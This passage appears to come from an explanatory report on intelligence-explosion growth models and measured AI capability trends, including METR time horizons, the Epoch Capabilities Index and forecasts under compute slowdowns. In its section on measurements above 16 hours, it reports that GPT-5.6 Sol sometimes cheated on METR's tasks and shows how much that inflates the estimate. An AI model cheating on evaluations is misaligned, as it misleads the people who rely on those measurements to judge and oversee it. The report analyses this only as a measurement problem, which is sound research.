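A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β is positive when ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially. The result can change if AI does the research. Let A be the computational efficiency of an AI system that can do a human researcher's job, and let C be a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

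dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

and the returns exponent is r = 1 + λ − β.

In the next table, λ stays at 0.75 and β varies. Every curve starts at 1 with the same initial speed, and time is in arbitrary units.

| Time | β = 0.5, r = 1.25 | β = 0.75, r = 1 | β = 1, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 3.9 | 2.56 million | 49 | 15 |

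With β = 0.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/4)⁴, which grows without bound as t approaches 4. With β = 1, it is A = (1 + t/4)⁴, so efficiency eventually grows as t⁴.

Ideas get harder to find in every column. Each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a given workforce can achieve, by 29% when β is 0.5 and by 50% when β is 1. But each doubling of A also doubles the workforce, which raises growth by 68%. On net, growth speeds up by 19% per doubling when β is 0.5 and slows by 16% when β is 1. The shape of the curve therefore depends on whether λ is larger than β, not on diminishing returns alone.

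The weakest step is L = CA, which treats better AI as more workers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It proposes tracking the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

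### Estimates from past research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research in the Forethought report that compared software progress with research effort. Their measure, also called r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model, this return to research equals λ/β. It exceeds 1 exactly when the returns exponent does, but the two numbers usually differ. In the singular example above, the exponent is 1.25 and the return to research is 1.5.

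They illustrate the threshold with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

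For real software, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4.

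They put the return at about 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that efficiency figures don't capture, then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. The lower range includes both acceleration (above 1) and slowdown (below 1).

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

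| Adjustment | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains from methods applied after pretraining | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new algorithms that need larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimates are a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would at first accelerate. The adjustments nearly triple the starting figure and then cut the result by 70%. An error in any of them could easily exceed the 0.2 difference between the median and 1.

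Davidson and Houlden also allow for duplicated work and for the part of research that depends on experiments rather than thinking. Even with their median values, progress would accelerate only mildly. Each doubling of software would take 3.4% less time than the one before, so progress would be 41% faster after ten doublings. This corresponds to r = 1.05 in dA/dt = kA^r.

Most of the speed in their model comes from an initial jump. They assume that full automation would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, based partly on surveys of very few AI researchers. In their simulations, the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress at recent rates into one year is about 60%, and the chance of fitting in at least ten years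 is about 20%. A developer could therefore see very fast progress even if the return to research were slightly below 1 and progress were slowing down.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers the partial automation that exists now. It multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if neither staff nor computing power grows.

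They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled every year. Doubling training computation adds about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. These figures imply that progress accelerates on its own if one more point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

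The best available estimate is that each point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI made no difference to their productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4.

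On these figures, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. Feedback this weak can't sustain an acceleration, but it still amplifies progress. If it stayed constant, a 1% increase in research effort from outside would eventually lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total increase of about 2.3%.

The comparison with the 15% threshold could be off in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give about 4% per point. But they also cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the present feedback would already exceed it. They add that the productivity gain per point has probably been rising. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research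 spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues analysed such combined loops in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the method tabulates how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates when the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of all the loops together, exceeds 1. The loops can pass that threshold together even if none would alone, but Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the full condition to future work.

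Feedback can also run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single company's progress is.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Critics of the idea of a software-driven explosion argue that researchers have to test their ideas and that large tests need computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) model this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. Extra thinking can largely replace experiments if σ is above 1, but progress needs both if σ is below 1.

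The table shows effective research effort in an invented case with fixed computing power, where labour and computing power start with equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort. In the earlier example, where λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the shape of the growth curve depends on σ. If σ is above 1, growth is still singular. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, labour counts for half as much, so the exponent falls to 0.875 and growth is slower than exponential. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off and efficiency grows only as t².

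Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. One version of the model gave 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, which keep growing, and it gave −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

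So the data support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption that is hard to test with these data. The inputs are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that share changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The reply is good if small experiments show which ideas will work at full size, but weaker if the best ideas help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which capability equals training computation, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of algorithms, A.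 If T is fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T.

Software can also be a bottleneck if AI can improve only some of the steps in training. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining steps.

### Rounds that take time

The equation dA/dt = f(A) treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next. Ord therefore also models progress in rounds:

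Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

The generation time is how long one round takes. If it stays fixed, growth cannot be singular, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast, though. With f(A) = A², the continuous model starting at 1 becomes infinite at time 1. In the model with rounds, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then about 10¹³, which would take three years if each round took six months.

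Singular growth in rounds requires that capability eventually pass every level and that the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, so infinitely many rounds fit into two units of time. But if the sequence is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit, and growth cannot be singular however much each round adds.

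Ord gives an example that he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing chip research take two years to double the speed of chips, and then run on the faster chips. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Each round multiplies speed by the same factor, so the singularity comes entirely from the rounds getting shorter.

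The time each round of improvement takes seems unlikely to shrink towards zero in practice. Ord notes that an AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains unless the slower parts improved too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit when research is very fast.

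Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could cut its duration to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore think training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That may be right for several rounds, but each round would still take some minimum time, which is enough for Ord to rule out singular growth.

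### From one exponential to another

Ord thinks the likely result is an explosion in phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When rounds cannot get shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided that each round still multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off like a logistic curve.

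In a hypothetical example, each round of improvement doubles capability. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the last, down to a minimum of three months. The first seven rounds take just under four years and raise capability 128-fold. After that, capability grows 16-fold a year, compared with twofold in the first year. By the end of the fifth year, capability is about 2,000 times its starting level, whereas without the three-month minimum it would have grown toward infinity by then.

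If each round added a fixed amount of capability instead of doubling it, growth would become linear once rounds reached their minimum length. The phases therefore depend on how much each round adds as well as how fast it runs. Ord presents them as a plausible path but gives no data showing that AI will follow it.

He also lists several possible limits to this growth. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner needs evidence and cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead. A system could also reach the limit of its chips, its type of algorithm or its training data much earlier, so different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

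In Forethought's model, the ceiling for training efficiency is between a million and 10¹⁶ times the level of the first AI able to automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden reach this range by estimating how much more efficiently people learn than such an AI would, and then how far human learning falls short of the best possible. They describe much of the second step as guesswork. The gains would be far larger than any that Epoch AI has recorded. The return to research falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling, so progress starts to slow well before reaching it, after roughly a 70-fold improvement at the median values.

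## Which curve AI progress has followed over time

Forecasters were fitting curves to technological progress, and disagreeing about their shape, long before language models existed. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the computing power that $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century. By his figures, the doubling time fell from about three years in the first half of the century to about one year at its end. By 2005 he was extrapolating such trends to predict human-level AI around 2029.

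Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected the dates of milestones from the Big Bang to modern technology and treated shorter gaps between them as faster growth in complexity. Everitt and colleagues report that he argued in 2002 that a logistic curve fitted these data better than an exponential, and that growth on his curve was fastest around 1990.

Neither curve describes the performance of AI. Kurzweil measured an input, and Modis measured complexity, which has no accepted unit. People who list milestones also tend to include more events from the recent past, so progress seems to speed up towards the present. Modis's turning point fell in the last few years of a record that covers billions of years, where a bend is hardest to see.

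### How METR measures and fits the time horizon

METR's series measures AI systems directly. Its current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

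An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve of this form:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A higher α means a more able system, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. It would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, a fifth as long, which is close to the ratio in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper.

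METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. METR therefore found the exponential trend rather than building it into the measurement.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

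### The doubling time depends on the start date

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and published doubling times for the old and new versions. The table adds the yearly growth each doubling time implies.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Growth per year | Revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
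| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

A change of method explains only part of this. The doubling time falls from 196 to 109 days even on the original tasks. The revision then made the recent trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. (The revised figure for 2019 still uses the old estimates for models released before 2023.)

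A later correction matters less. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, and there have been seven or eight doublings since early 2024, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

The remaining acceleration could be a switch to a faster exponential or the part of a super-exponential curve observed so far. Both would produce shorter doubling times for later start dates. After a switch, the doubling time would stay at its new level, but on a super-exponential curve it would keep shrinking.

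There is some support for a switch. In a forum comment on METR's data, Korenblit reports fitting two straight lines joined at a break in early 2024, the second more than seven times as steep as the first. But anyone who looks for a break after seeing the chart is likely to find one, and the revised series has only 11 leading models. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the shorter period since 2024.

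### Measurements above 16 hours

The newest systems should help settle the question, but METR's tasks are too short to measure them reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. In February 2026, METR (2026) described the test as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

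In June, METR (2026) calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways because the model sometimes cheated on the tasks.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in METR's table.

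The result is compatible with every trend in that table. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes before the March correction. A doubling time of 196 days would raise that to about 11 hours after seven months, 131 days to about 16 hours, and 89 days to about 28 hours. METR's standard method therefore puts GPT-5.6 Sol on the old, slow trend, but leaving out the cheating puts it well above the fast one.

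In January, one of the method's main authors had already written for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### A linear index beside an exponential horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the shortage of long tasks by combining many tests. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it uses item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions together from right and wrong answers. The drawback is that its points, unlike minutes of human work, have no meaning outside the index.

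Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later update estimates about 14 points a year since September 2024. So the index rises linearly over the same period that METR's horizon grows exponentially.

The two can describe the same progress. A horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles about 4.1 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 3.5 points on the index:

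horizon = starting horizon × 2^(points gained/3.5)

A gain of 14 points then multiplies the horizon by 16. Elo ratings are related to Bradley–Terry strength in the same way, because both Elo ratings and ability in item-response theory measure the odds of success on a logarithmic scale.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this relation using METR's data. They estimated each system's ability from its successes and failures, allowing the link between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match. They conclude that METR's method may be measuring ability as much as task length.

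Despite the match, some doublings of the horizon are harder than others. Tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line for tasks longer than a day either. If difficulty levelled off again at some length, the horizon could rise sharply while ability rose at its usual pace, and a forecaster might mistake that for super-exponential growth.

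Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The index uses a different collection of tests from METR's, so this is good evidence that METR's change of tasks did not create the 2024 acceleration. The index has not sped up comparably since then, which favours a switch to a faster trend over continuous acceleration, at least on the logarithmic scale.

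### Exponential, logistic and super-exponential fits

METR's original paper compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic (singular) trends. The exponential fitted much better for models released up to March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, does not try to choose among more flexible curves because it had only 12 leading models to fit, and a curve with more parameters would probably fit the noise.

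METR now calls a logistic curve a "poor fit" because growth has not visibly slowed. Its better argument is that tiny changes in early data can greatly change the ceiling a logistic predicts. The next table shows why by comparing an invented logistic, which has a ceiling of 64 hours, with the exponential it follows at first. Both start by doubling every four months.

| Time from the logistic's midpoint | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
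|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | 1 hour | 0.98 hours | 2% |
| 16 months before | 4 hours | 3.8 hours | 6% |
| 1 year before | 8 hours | 7.1 hours | 11% |
| 8 months before | 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 20% |
| Midpoint | 64 hours | 32 hours | 50% |
| 8 months after | 256 hours | 51 hours | 80% |

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it first resembles by a fraction equal to the logistic's value divided by its ceiling. A year before the midpoint, this shortfall is 11%, whereas METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 47% below the central estimate to 128% above it. So small a shortfall can't be detected in data this uncertain, so the record gives little reason to reject a logistic in general, though it can rule out one with a low ceiling.

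The S-curve of Ge and colleagues is an example. It reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, in June 2025. Two models in their sample from around that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the sample, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks, with a wide interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about three times the implied ceiling. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same criticism with a chart of the first model released after the analysis.

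The exponential forecast was also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every 196 days from there gives about 2.4 hours by late November, when METR's estimates for the leading models were 2.9 and 4.8 hours.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the base model's capability by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. They estimate that base capability grew fastest in November 2024 and that the reasoning factor would grow fastest in June 2026. The resulting forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until July 2026, then levels off just when METR's measurements stop being reliable.

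There is also a proof that a product of several logistic curves, one for each technology, can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off, provided their midpoints are evenly spaced. In this idealised product, the growth rate falls as each technology matures. But recorded growth sped up in 2024, so for this model to fit, new technologies would have to bring larger or quicker gains than old ones.

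*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) makes the widest comparison. Moss used item-response theory to fit four curves to ability over time: a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially; a quadratic, which means it grows super-exponentially; a power law that could bend either way; and an S-curve. He scored each curve by how well it predicted single results left out of the fit, and the scores were nearly equal.

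The forecasts differ far more than the fits.

| Path of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

These dates are averages, and the intervals for the first three paths overlap. Moss also tried a path that becomes infinite on a finite date, but his estimate of that date only reproduced his starting assumption, so the data provided no information about it. His power law was evidence against growth slower than exponential, but he based the main analysis on the revised tasks, which leave out the slower years before 2023.

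Predicting a left-out result from the middle of the record is also much easier than predicting how next year's model will perform. Nguyen and Fithian held out whole groups of related tasks, which is a good test of how they convert human time into difficulty but not of a trend over time. The proper test would be to fit each curve to early models and score it on later ones, but it would have little statistical power today because there are so few models and the latest ones exceed the range METR can measure.

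### What happens if the inputs stop growing exponentially

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes that a trend nobody understands should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this rule gives the present trend another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. But like the doubling times, these estimates depend on the chosen start date. If the present trend began in early 2024, it is about two and a half years old, and the same calculation gives a 44% chance that it ends within two years.

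Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used OpenAI's spending between 2018 and 2025 to estimate its computing power for research and training. That computing power grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models.

In their model, the horizon is a power law in AC, where C is the computing power used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power. They use Jones's equation from the previous section, with experimental computing in place of researchers. Once growth is steady, the model gives

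growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

where γ is the exponent of the power law. Halving the growth rate of computing power would eventually halve the growth rate of the horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Methods hardly vary within a family, so any difference should come mainly from computing power. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training computation. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other tests, and the relation levelled off slightly among the largest models.

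The acceleration in 2024 fits this model poorly, because the model assumes constant growth from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon's growth rate doubled, then either computing power began to grow twice as fast or each increase in computing power began to extend the horizon further. Reinforcement learning could explain the second possibility. It started as a small share of training computation, so developers could expand it much faster than the total. This extra growth would fade once reinforcement learning took up a large share.

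Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Both results start from the older seven-month doubling time.

If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each quadruple every year, and the horizon is proportional to their product, the horizon grows 16-fold a year. If computing power then stopped growing, and λ and β were both 0.5, efficiency would grow as (1 + 0.69t)², where t is the number of years since the stop.

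| Years after the stop | Horizon, inputs still growing | Horizon, computing power fixed | Index gain, inputs still growing | Index gain, computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.9 | 14 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 256 | 5.7 | 28 points | 9 points |
| 3 | 4,096 | 9.5 | 42 points | 11 points |

If spending slowed, the horizon would change from exponential growth to growth with the square of time, and the index from a straight line to a logarithmic curve. Neither new curve has a ceiling, but for the first few years the index could easily be mistaken for a logistic curve levelling off, so the slowdown might look like a limit to intelligence.

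Growth in research labour could reduce the slowdown. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let efficiency depend on researchers as well as experiments. If the two had equal weight and research labour kept quadrupling every year, efficiency and the horizon would both still double every year after computing power stopped growing. Growth would stay exponential, but at a much lower rate. No company can quadruple its human staff every year for long, so AI systems would have to supply the labour.
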